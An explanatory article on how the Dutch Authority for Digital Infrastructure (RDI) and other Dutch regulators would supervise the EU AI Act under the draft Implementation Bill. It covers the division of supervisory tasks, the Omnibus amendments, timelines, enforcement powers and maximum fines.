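# The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) and supervision of the EU AI Act in the Netherlands

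## The RDI and the authorities the AI Act requires

The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI) is the Dutch inspectorate for telecommunications, radio equipment and digital infrastructure. It is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (the Ministry of Economic Affairs until February 2026) and was called Agentschap Telecom until 2023. The Dutch government intends to make it one of the main supervisors of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets EU-wide rules for AI systems and models according to their risk.

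The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies directly. Member states do most of the supervision and must name their own authorities and give them powers. In the Netherlands this requires a national law, the Implementation Bill, which the government published as a draft for consultation on 20 April 2026. State Secretary W.J.M. Aerdts explained the plan in a letter of the same day, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), the lower house's file on new European proposals. The RDI gets its tasks and powers under the AI Act only once parliament has passed the bill and it has taken effect. Until then, any work it does on AI rests on older laws.

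### An inspectorate for networks and devices

The RDI's staff grew by a third between 2021 and 2025, from 373.8 to 497.4 full-time equivalents, according to its 2025 annual report, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*. Its turnover rose from €60.7 million to €101.5 million over the same period.

As part of its work, the RDI distributes scarce radio frequencies, grants rights to use them and acts against interference. Its auctions of regional radio frequencies in 2025 raised more than €5.5 million. Before the NATO summit of June 2025, it arranged a temporary shutdown of solar panel installations within 1,500 metres of about ten antennas of C2000, the emergency services' radio network, because equipment attached to the panels can disturb the signal.

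The RDI's checks on radio equipment and other devices come closest to what the AI Act requires. In the second quarter of 2025, it spent eleven days at Schiphol airport with Customs and the food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA), checking goods from large online platforms, mostly electronics and toys. A large share proved unreliable. Products from such platforms often lack documentation, a Dutch manual or a correct CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. Some also have technical faults that could cause a fire or disrupt networks. The RDI describes product regulation as essentially a system of trust, in which compliance starts with correct paperwork. The AI Act's rules for AI in products build on this system and share its weakness of relying heavily on manufacturers whom an inspector may never meet.

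In 2025 the RDI measured mobile coverage in 36 municipalities and found that operators met their obligations. It also received 27 reports of serious security incidents from telecom companies. It inspected how 21 providers of essential services in energy and digital infrastructure keep track of their critical equipment, and found no violations. A new Dutch cybersecurity law, which implements the European NIS2 directive, will bring thousands more organisations under the RDI's supervision. The RDI also decides which organisations may issue and test for European cybersecurity certificates. In the first half of 2025 it admitted two certification bodies and seven laboratories. This experience is useful for the AI Act, which requires similar vetting of the organisations that assess AI systems.

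The RDI dates its supervision of AI to 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. That supervision covers AI within the RDI's existing fields. Aerdts's letter to the Tweede Kamer gives the example of algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and secure, which the RDI can already oversee. The inspectorate runs an AI Lab, whose staff follow new AI capabilities and their risks, help inspectors gather legally sound evidence, and take part in public debate.

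### What the AI Act regulates

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or bring it to market under their own name, and a smaller set on deployers, who use one in their work. How heavy the duties are depends on the system.

The AI Act forbids some practices outright, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to also ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images or recordings of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.

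High-risk systems are legal but have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and documentation. A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product under existing EU product law, provided that this law requires an outside party to assess the product. Annex III covers about thirty uses of AI in eight areas:

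- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document that judgement and show it to the authorities on request.

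The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as radio equipment, lifts, toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, they apply only through the product's own legislation. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left radio equipment in Section A. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The table of products in the Dutch government's April letter still lists machinery in Section A, which is out of date.

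Transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators. People must be able to know when they are talking to a machine, when a system is reading their emotions, or when AI made what they see.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can be used for many tasks. The European Commission, not national authorities, supervises them through its AI Office. In practice, it is harder to separate a model from a system built on it, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office more of these systems to supervise. The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also has sole charge of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The first rule has exceptions, including AI in Annex I products and AI in critical infrastructure. These are the two fields in which the Dutch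 government wants the RDI to supervise high-risk AI, so the change takes little work away from the RDI.

### The kinds of authority

A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it. EU countries already have such authorities for ordinary products, and in the Netherlands the RDI is the one for radio equipment. The AI Act requires every country to have at least one for AI and to choose one as its single point of contact for the Commission and the public. This role carries no power over the other supervisors. The Omnibus expanded it somewhat by allowing a national authority that suspects a violation in a system under the AI Office's control to send a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act.

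A notified body examines certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale and certifies those that meet the requirements. A notifying authority is a public authority that assesses organisations that apply to become notified bodies, reports the successful ones to the Commission and monitors them from then on, but does not certify AI systems itself. In the Netherlands, the notifying authority for a type of product is usually a minister, while officials of an inspectorate do the work.

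Many high-risk AI systems are never assessed by a notified body. Within Annex III, only biometric systems may need such an assessment. In the other seven areas, which include critical infrastructure, providers assess their own systems. The first independent check under the Act of an AI system that helps run a telecom network may therefore well be an inspection after the system has come into use.

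Two further kinds of supervisor draw their powers mainly from other laws. One kind, the fundamental rights authorities, enforces EU law that protects rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The government's list of these authorities, published in autumn 2024, includes the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms. Article 77 of the AI Act entitles them to documentation they need for their own work. Since the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can still approach companies directly where other laws give them that right.

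A sectoral supervisor oversees AI in its own field without enforcing the AI Act. The Authority for Consumers and Markets, for instance, can already intervene when a company uses algorithms to mislead consumers.

One organisation can have several of these roles. The AP is already a fundamental rights authority and would also become a market surveillance authority under the bill. The RDI would be a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, and some of its officials would do the work of a notifying authority.

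### One device, from assessment to inspection

A wireless alarm for lone workers might include an AI component that recognises a fall and calls for help. Before selling the alarm, the manufacturer must determine whether the AI is high-risk. The AI is a safety component because its purpose is to limit danger to the wearer. A function that only saved battery power would not be a safety component unless its failure put someone's health or safety at risk.

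The next condition is that radio equipment law requires outside assessment of the alarm. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the Act on this point, so outside assessment no longer counts if the law requires it solely for reasons other than health and safety. They give the use of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples of such reasons, and both are central to the RDI's work on radio equipment. Much of the AI in radio devices will therefore probably never be high-risk under Annex I, and the RDI's task there may be smaller than the words "radio equipment" suggest. This example assumes, however, that the alarm does need outside assessment because a failed call would endanger the wearer.

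The manufacturer then follows the procedure in radio equipment law, with the AI requirements added. A notified body examines the device and its AI together. If radio equipment law allows the manufacturer to rely on harmonised standards (technical standards that count as proof of compliance) instead, the manufacturer can do so without a notified body, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

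A notified body needs recognition from the notifying authority, which for radio equipment is the Minister of Economic Affairs. Bodies already recognised under product law may temporarily assess AI in the products that law covers, if their earlier vetting covered certain AI Act requirements for notified bodies. They have until January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

Once the alarm is on sale, the market surveillance authority takes over. Under the Dutch plan, that is the RDI, which would check the alarm's radio functions anyway. The RDI could demand the technical documentation, examine the device and order the manufacturer to repair a fault. If the alarm missed a fall and a worker was seriously harmed, the manufacturer would have to report the incident.

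Other authorities could also become involved. If the alarm missed falls by women more often than falls by men, the Institute for Human Rights could ask the RDI for the manufacturer's documentation. The AP could use its powers under privacy law to investigate what happens to the wearer's location data, without needing the RDI. If the manufacturer had built the alarm on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the model and the RDI would still supervise the alarm.

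### When the duties apply

Much of this is still to come. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the official text. It changes the timetable mainly by postponing the high-risk rules.

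| Duties | Apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices in the original Act | February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | new |
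| At least one national regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

*Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives the date for the two new bans. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. One of the new deadlines concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators advise developers who are building a system on how to comply with the Act. The AI Office may now also set up a sandbox at EU level for the systems under its control.

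Some alarms will remain exempt from the high-risk requirements after August 2028. A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date may keep selling that model under the exemption until it significantly changes the design. An inspector will therefore have to establish when a model first came on the market before checking whether it complies.

The European Parliament and Council gave the lateness of technical standards and national authorities as the main reasons for the delay. The Dutch government, for example, told the Tweede Kamer that it had chosen to design the supervision carefully and accepted that its law would probably come later than the Act prescribes. The Omnibus has largely relieved that problem for high-risk systems, but not for the prohibitions and transparency duties. Companies must already observe these, but no Dutch market surveillance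 authority can enforce them under the AI Act until the Implementation Bill takes effect.

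## Dividing supervision: the joint advice and the government's proposal

Many Dutch regulators were already dealing with AI in their own fields when the government began to plan for the AI Act. The government asked two of them, the RDI and the AP, to advise on how to divide the new work, in consultation with the rest. The RDI chaired the regulators' working group on AI supervision, and the AP coordinated the supervision of algorithms. Their *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the last of three letters to the ministers responsible, says that supervisors should resolve the Act's complexity among themselves and not pass it on to the organisations they supervise.

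Twenty other supervisors took part, according to an RDI statement on the second letter. They held workshops and exchanged papers, and two umbrella bodies, one of them the council of national inspectorates, approved each letter. The advice is therefore a negotiated position among organisations with a stake in the result, and the AP was recommending a large new task for itself. The inspectorates that would have received much of this work under a different division agreed to the advice, which counts in its favour, although an inspectorate short of staff may also be glad to avoid a new duty.

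The EU was still negotiating the Act when the AP and the RDI sent their first letter on 7 November 2023, so they mostly outlined options. They proposed leaving AI in regulated products to the existing product supervisors, and described two ways to divide the Annex III areas. In the second letter, of 16 May 2024, they chose between the two for each area, and added advice on prohibited practices, fundamental rights authorities and the regulatory sandbox. In the letter of 7 November 2024, they addressed most of the remaining issues, including Annex I products, the transparency duties and cooperation between supervisors.

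### Sectoral or central supervision for Annex III

The AP and the RDI could assign each Annex III area to the sectoral supervisor whose field is closest to it. The Inspectorate of Education would then become the market surveillance authority for software that assesses pupils, and the Netherlands Labour Authority (NLA) for recruitment tools. Alternatively, one broad authority could take most of the areas and draw on the sectoral supervisors' knowledge. The country would need a broad authority in any case, because parts of Annex III, such as access to public services, do not belong to any one sectoral supervisor. The open question was how many other areas that authority should cover.

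The supervisors drew up a sheet for each area, listing the arguments for and against each candidate. They concluded that the sectoral option was unsuitable in most areas.

They argue first that a school inspector can see what an AI system does in a classroom but usually has no authority over the company that built it. Market surveillance under the AI Act covers the whole chain, from the provider through importers and distributors to the school as deployer, and much of it concerns the provider. AP chair Aleid Wolfsen added in the RDI statement that providers often develop AI for more than one sector, so a single authority can keep an overview.

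The work is also product supervision under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, and an inspectorate would have to be equipped for it. Supervising most Annex III areas also requires broad knowledge of fundamental rights. A sectoral supervisor may protect particular rights in its own field, but the AI Act covers risks to equal treatment, privacy and legal protection together.

The AP and RDI concluded that the sectoral option would greatly extend the inspectorates' powers and the range of companies they oversee, which would fit poorly with their existing role. Each inspectorate would also have to build and pay for its own AI expertise.

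A lack of experience with products cannot explain why recruitment software should go to the AP rather than the NLA. The NLA already supervises products such as lifts and pressure equipment, while the AP is not a product supervisor. In the second letter, the advisers acknowledged that product supervision works differently from privacy supervision and that the AP would have to organise itself specially for it. The better reasons for choosing the AP are its knowledge of algorithms and rights, and the saving from building expertise once. That saving would shrink if AI became so common in a sector that its inspectorate needed the same expertise anyway.

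The Act left little to decide in some areas. For law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, it requires supervision by the data protection authority or another body that meets comparable conditions. For AI directly connected with financial services, it points to the existing financial supervisors. In the Netherlands these are the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which oversees how firms treat their customers, and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, which oversees their soundness. The advisers also thought the same supervisor should apply both financial law and the AI Act, because on some points a firm that complies with financial law is presumed to comply with the Act.

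Critical infrastructure is the only area where the advisers recommended sectoral supervision even though the Act does not favour it. They proposed the RDI and the Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT), which already supervise both products and infrastructure.

### The case for knowledge of the sector

Whether an AI system is acceptable often depends on where and how people use it, and sectoral supervisors know that context best. The advisers had written in 2023 that supervisors must assess AI systems in the context of their use. In its May 2026 *Consultatiereactie* to the draft law, the Dutch Banking Association (NVB) called the sectoral supervisors' knowledge of context crucial and asked why the AP, rather than the AFM and DNB, should oversee AI that banks use to recruit and manage staff.

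The AP and RDI replied to such objections that sectoral supervisors would keep all their existing powers. These supervisors would also report problems to the market surveillance authority and have a say in its priorities. When something went wrong, the supervisors would decide together where in the chain to act. For example, the AP could order a provider to correct its software for every school at once, while the Inspectorate of Education could hold a school responsible for using it badly. The AP and RDI believed that the AP's power over the system itself would strengthen supervision in the sector.

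An example in the third letter shows why that cooperation matters. In it, nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to violate the Act and possibly to discriminate. The market surveillance authority could order a recall and restrict the system's use until the provider has repaired it, but schools would lose their means of assessment. The AP would have the final word on whether the product breaks the rules and also on how quickly to withdraw it in the middle of a school year, which is a question about education.

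The quality of the reply therefore depends on the consultation behind it. The advisers recognised this and made their plan conditional on extra money for the sectoral supervisors and a legal basis for sharing information.

The Act assigns supervision to the financial supervisors only where AI is directly connected with financial services, which excludes banks' recruitment tools because hiring staff is not a financial service. Yet the government wants the financial supervisors to oversee financial institutions for transparency duties and some prohibited practices. The NVB noted that, for transparency, the government had not made clear whether the test is being a financial institution or providing a financial service. If the test is being a financial institution, the exclusion of recruitment tools looks less consistent.

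### Products, transparency and prohibited practices

For Annex I products, the same considerations favour dividing the work. Five authorities already supervise the products in Section A: the RDI, the NLA, the ILT, the consumer product authority NVWA and the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ). They deal with manufacturers and can act against unsafe products. They may lack knowledge of AI, but that is easier to add than an entire system of product supervision. The Act also takes the existing authorities as its starting point. The NVWA would therefore continue to inspect toys, including those with AI.

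To make up for gaps in expertise, the AP and RDI proposed that each authority learn enough to judge the effects of AI in its own field and turn to the RDI for specialist help. They could not estimate how many extra staff this would take. Product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies in the supply chain, which made it hard to count how many each authority would supervise.

Some boundaries also remained unclear. The NLA supervises machines for professional use, but if the AI in such a machine fails and makes food unsafe, the NVWA also has an interest. The advisers wanted the RDI to take charge of systems that did not fit within a single product field, and to have the powers to match.

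For the transparency duties, they preferred a single supervisor to a division along the lines of Annexes I and III. Many of the systems concerned, such as a municipality's chatbot or an image generator, are not high-risk, and others serve several areas. A division would still have required another authority for everything outside the two annexes. The transparency duties also have a different purpose from the high-risk rules, because they protect people from deception rather than making companies control dangers to health, safety and rights.

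This is a convincing case for one supervisor, but a weaker one for choosing the AP. Privacy expertise matters for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but deepfakes are arguably closer to the work of the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which supervises online platforms under the Digital Services Act, or of the Dutch Media Authority. The advisers named both of these authorities as necessary partners, but chose the AP largely because it would already have a broad role under Annex III and coordinate the supervision of algorithms.

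The advisers used a similar argument for prohibited practices. Most of the original bans concern biometrics or policing and are closely related to Annex III uses that the AP would supervise. The bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people overlap with consumer law, which the ACM enforces, but the advisers recommended that the AP supervise these too, for efficiency. In the third letter they made an exception for financial institutions, where the AFM would supervise these two bans.

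### What the government adopted

In the April letter to parliament, Aerdts wanted organisations to deal with supervisors they already knew where possible, and a single authority to cover areas without an existing supervisor (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The table compares the letter with the joint advice.

| Part of the AI Act | Joint advice, 2023–2024 | Government letter, April 2026 |
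|---|---|---|
| **Annex I products** | | |
| Toys; gas appliances | NVWA | NVWA |
| Machinery (now in Section B); protective equipment | NVWA for consumer goods, NLA for professional goods | Same |
| Lifts; pressure equipment; equipment for explosive atmospheres | NLA | NLA |
| Recreational craft; cableways | ILT | ILT |
| Radio equipment | RDI | RDI |
| Medical devices, including diagnostic tests | IGJ | IGJ |
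| Section B, such as vehicles, rail and aviation | ILT, with aviation security undecided | Not assigned |
| **Annex III areas** | | |
| Biometrics | AP | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT | RDI or ILT |
| Education; employment | AP | AP |
| Public benefits and services; emergency calls | AP | AP |
| Credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB, with AP outside financial services | Same |
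| Law enforcement; migration, asylum and borders | AP | AP |
| Administration of justice | AP, with safeguards for judicial independence | Two judicial authorities |
| Democratic processes | AP | AP |
| **Other tasks** | | |
| Prohibited practices | AP, with AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions | Same |
| Transparency duties | AP, with AFM and DNB for most duties of financial institutions | AP, with AFM and DNB for financial institutions |
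| Coordination | AP and RDI | AP and RDI |
| Single point of contact | Not assigned | RDI |
| Notifying authority | Existing authorities for products, RDI for other or wider applications | Existing ministers for products, Minister of Economic Affairs for biometrics |
| Fundamental rights authorities | At least the Institute for Human Rights and AP | Both, plus four judicial authorities |

Aerdts wrote that the government had largely followed the advice. In Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*, Wolfsen described it as almost completely adopted. Wolfsen's description is fair for the choice of supervisors, since the courts are the only Annex III area that the government assigned to a different supervisor than the advice had proposed.

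The advisers wanted the RDI to have powers over AI products that cross the boundaries between supervisors, but the Implementation Bill (*Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*) limits its powers over Annex I products to radio equipment. Under the bill, the RDI could bring the authorities together over a borderline case but could not take over the case.

The government also went further than the advisers in separating AI supervision from privacy supervision within the AP. The AP had wanted the new task to be separately recognisable. Under the bill, one board member other than the chair would be responsible for AI supervision, and the AP could not make decisions on it without that member's vote.

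Members of parliament questioned the number of authorities. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions to the government, the liberal VVD objected that Aerdts had explained how the government would spread supervision but not why. Several other parties asked how the government would prevent conflicting interpretations. The spread follows partly from the Act, whose starting point is that existing product and financial supervisors do this work in their own fields. Seven of the ten proposed authorities are such supervisors. A country may depart from that starting point if it gives reasons, but the Dutch government saw no reason to. It was mainly free to decide who would supervise everything else, and it gave most of that work to the AP.

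### Ten authorities or eight

The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* puts the number of authorities at eight: the AP, RDI, ILT, NVWA, NLA, IGJ, AFM and DNB. The government counts ten because it includes two judicial authorities that the firm lists separately. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise high-risk AI that most courts use in the administration of justice. The president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division would do the same for that division, the part of the Council of State that hears appeals against government decisions.

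Under Article 2.2 of the bill, both are market surveillance authorities, so ten is the correct legal count. But Article 2.5 takes away most of the powers that normally come with the title, including the bill's powers to enter premises, impose orders and issue fines. This protects the courts' independence, which the Act requires supervisors to respect.

People would instead have a complaints procedure. Anyone who believes that a court has broken the AI Act in its judicial work could ask the procurator general to request a Supreme Court investigation, though not into the content of a ruling. The Supreme Court would then decide in writing whether the court had violated the Act. It is therefore reasonable to count eight authorities with ordinary enforcement powers.

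### The unclear split between the AFM and DNB

The letter and the bill differ on the roles of the financial supervisors. In the letter, Aerdts gave the AFM alone supervision of the bans on manipulation and exploitation at financial institutions, and gave the AFM and DNB joint supervision of the transparency duties. Article 2.2 of the bill instead lists both the AFM and DNB, alongside the AP, for prohibited practices, but only the AFM and the AP for transparency.

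A later ministerial regulation could resolve part of this mismatch. It would limit each authority's role to certain categories of companies, so it could narrow DNB's role in supervising prohibited practices. But because it could only limit roles, it could not give DNB the role in transparency that the bill leaves out. Either the bill would have to change to include that role, or the government would have to abandon what it told parliament.

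The AFM's understanding of the plan matches the bill. In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), an assessment of whether it could carry out the new tasks, the AFM expected to be the only supervisor of transparency at financial institutions. It would supervise about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB, in addition to some 6,600 firms that it licenses itself. It also expected to share with DNB the supervision of certain banned forms of profiling and crime prediction. This would explain why DNB appears in the bill's provision on prohibited practices, although Aerdts did not mention such a role.

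The diagram attached to the letter, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, and Loyens & Loeff's summary of the plan both group the AFM and DNB together for all these tasks, which obscures the problem.

The AFM considered its tasks feasible under certain conditions but objected to the division itself. For credit scoring, the AFM and DNB would each supervise the lenders they had licensed, so they would apply the same rule to different companies. The AFM might also find that a bank's chatbot misleads customers while the cause lies in an AI system that DNB supervises. The AFM wants both authorities to supervise the prohibitions and the high-risk rules, with the AFM covering the treatment of customers and DNB covering financial soundness. The NVB also asked for a clearer division and warned that until the regulation appears, it may be uncertain which supervisor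 is responsible in a particular case.

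## What the RDI would supervise and how it could enforce

Compared with the AP, the RDI would enforce only a small part of the AI Act. It would supervise high-risk AI in radio equipment, high-risk AI in part of the country's critical infrastructure, and the organisations that certify biometric systems.

The *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* splits this remit between two laws. The RDI would use the powers in chapter 3 of the bill for infrastructure and biometrics. Article 1.2 excludes Annex I products, such as radio equipment, from that chapter, so the bill adds AI to the Telecommunications Act, under which the RDI already inspects radio equipment. The maximum fines are the same under both laws, and the other powers are similar.

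### Infrastructure and telecom networks

Annex III's critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The bill designates both the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate (for the RDI) and the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management (for the ILT). A later ministerial regulation would divide the sectors between them. The RDI already inspects energy and digital infrastructure, so it will presumably supervise AI in those sectors, but a heating company cannot yet tell from the bill which inspectorate would supervise it.

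What the RDI would supervise depends largely on what counts as a safety component. A non-binding explanatory recital in the AI Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

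On that reading, much of the AI in a telecom network is not high-risk. An algorithm that routes traffic around a broken cable is part of how the network functions, and one that detects intruders serves cybersecurity, so neither is a safety component. Under the bill, the RDI would continue to supervise both using its existing powers under telecom law. It can ask whether such an algorithm might bring down a network, but cannot require the algorithm to meet the AI Act's standards for documentation or training data.

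The RDI would also need to know which high-risk systems exist. The AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems for critical infrastructure nationally instead of in the EU database. Article 7.2 of the bill has a heading for this register but no text yet.

### Certifiers of biometric systems

A provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. The Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate would recognise these bodies, and RDI officials would examine whether applicants are competent and independent of the companies whose systems they assess. The minister would then notify the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not.

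The AI Act requires that the people who decide on recognition are not the ones who assessed the applicant. The Dutch arrangement can meet this fairly easily, because RDI officials can do the assessment and someone else in the ministry can take the decision. Once a body is recognised, the RDI would monitor it and could fine it for breaking the rules.

For biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority itself act as the notified body. In the Netherlands that would be the AP, so the RDI would have no part in certifying a facial recognition system for the police.

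The AP and RDI had proposed a larger role for the RDI here. It would handle applicants seeking recognition under several product laws, or under the AI Act alone, and would advise most other authorities on the AI side of the applications they receive. The bill gives the minister this task only for biometrics and, through the Telecommunications Act, for radio equipment. An organisation that wants to certify AI in lifts and toys would have to apply to the Minister of Social Affairs for lifts and the Minister of Health for toys.

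### Cases on the boundary

When faulty AI in a professional machine makes food unsafe, both the NLA and the NVWA have an interest, and the AP and RDI could not tell whether the NLA or the NVWA would be responsible under the machinery rules. Their general approach was to give the formal decision to the authority whose existing work is closest to the issue. On that basis, the NLA would probably decide on the machine, while the NVWA could act against the food under food law, and the RDI would have no power over either.

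The Omnibus has made this case harder to settle because the draft bill predates the move of machinery to Section B. The government will have to update the bill before it can say with certainty which authority enforces which rules.

The bill adds AI separately to each product law, including those on medical devices, cableways and recreational craft, and each authority can act only under its own law. The advisers had proposed that the RDI lead on systems that span several product laws, where it might have enforced the rules alone or with other authorities, but the bill does not give it that role.

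A wireless insulin pump is covered by both medical device and radio equipment law. If its AI is high-risk under both, the IGJ and the RDI could each act and would have to avoid duplicating their work. If a manufacturer sold one AI module, without any radio function, for use in lifts and cable cars, the NLA would examine it in lifts and the ILT in cable cars. The two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same software, and the RDI could only try to get them to agree.

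Another problem is that EU laws differ on which sectors are critical. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the CER directive on the resilience of critical organisations both cover the oil sector, which Annex III of the AI Act does not mention. An AI system that shuts the valves of a gas pipeline when it detects a leak could therefore be high-risk, while the same system in an oil pipeline would not be, at least under this heading. The RDI could not use its AI Act powers against the supplier of the oil pipeline's system. Under cybersecurity law, a supervisor could still check how the pipeline operator manages its digital risks, but that law places duties on the operator, not the company that built the AI.

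The advisers' proposal on product domains would not have helped in this case, because no authority can enforce high-risk rules against a system that is not high-risk. Only the EU can bring such a system under those rules, by extending Annex III.

### Inspections and orders

To illustrate the powers in chapter 3, suppose a company sells an AI system that monitors transformers in electricity substations and cuts the power when it detects a risk of fire. The company has assessed the system itself, as the AI Act allows. The system later fails to react, and a substation burns down.

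The company must report a serious incident. If the fire has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the electricity supply, the company must report within two days of learning of the incident. The RDI could then demand the technical documentation and the data used to develop the system. It could ask for the source code only if it needed the code to judge compliance and had found other tests insufficient. Its officials could also inspect business premises without warning.

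Article 3.2 would let officials enter a home without the resident's consent if the relevant papers or equipment are there. They would first need authorisation from an examining magistrate, and would have to explain why the entry is proportionate and why a less intrusive step would not be enough.

The Raad voor de rechtspraak, in its *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), found the justification for this power of entry insufficient. The Raad is the national council for the judiciary and advises on bills that affect the courts. It noted that in criminal cases a magistrate can authorise entry only under strict conditions, such as suspicion of a serious offence. The government's explanatory memorandum compares the power with one in the Telecommunications Act. The Raad replied that the telecom power protects the economy and public order, which differ in kind from better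 supervision of AI, and asked why such an intrusion is necessary under the European Convention on Human Rights. The power would be less new for the RDI than for the AP, since the Telecommunications Act already contains the comparable provision, but this does not answer the Raad's question about necessity.

Article 3.3 would allow officials to obtain an AI system, or access to one, under a false identity. An RDI inspector could pose as a customer to check whether a company sells the same version it showed the authorities, since a software provider that recognises an inspector could supply a different one. The inspector would then have to write a report stating why the deception was necessary, what false details they gave, and what happened during the examination. The bill does not require a judge's approval for using a false identity.

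If the RDI finds a violation, it could order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. It could also act when a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. This power is important in infrastructure because no outside body checks the classification beforehand. The RDI could even issue an order against a system that meets every requirement if it still endangers people.

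Besides fining a company that ignores an order, the RDI could carry out the necessary measures itself at the company's expense or, under general administrative law, impose a penalty that rises for as long as the violation continues. Article 3.9 would also let it charge the company for the cost of supervision, at rates the minister sets.

Article 3.4 would let the RDI issue orders to third parties when a system poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The RDI could require whoever controls a website or app to remove content, restrict access or display a warning. If that person does not comply in time, the RDI could turn to an online service provider, such as a hosting company. Each order would need a magistrate's authorisation, and none may lead to the blocking or filtering of internet traffic. The RDI could therefore have a hosting company take a dangerous service offline, but could not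 have internet providers block it nationwide. This may leave the RDI with few options against a service hosted abroad by an uncooperative company.

### How high a fine could be

The bill takes its maximum fines from Article 99 of the AI Act. For most violations of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For giving an authority incorrect or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%.

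If the company in the example had a turnover of €900 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be €27 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. For misleading the RDI about the fire, the maximum would be €9 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules.

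These are upper limits, and the RDI would have to consider factors such as how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated. The RDI could not impose the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, because they are for prohibited practices, which it would not supervise.

The Raad voor de rechtspraak expects companies to appeal more often than average, partly because the fines are relatively high, and expects some cases to be unusually complex. It still does not expect the courts' workload to increase substantially. The number of appeals will depend largely on how often the authorities use their powers.

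### A minister as supervisor

The articles of the bill designate the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate and do not name the RDI, whose officials would act on the minister's behalf. This is common in Dutch law, where an inspectorate is part of a ministry and its powers formally belong to the minister.

Article 70 of the AI Act, however, requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The ministry also promotes the digital economy, and one of the officials due to sign the bill is the State Secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty. The minister would formally hold the power to fine a Dutch AI company or take its product off the market, and might also want that company to grow.

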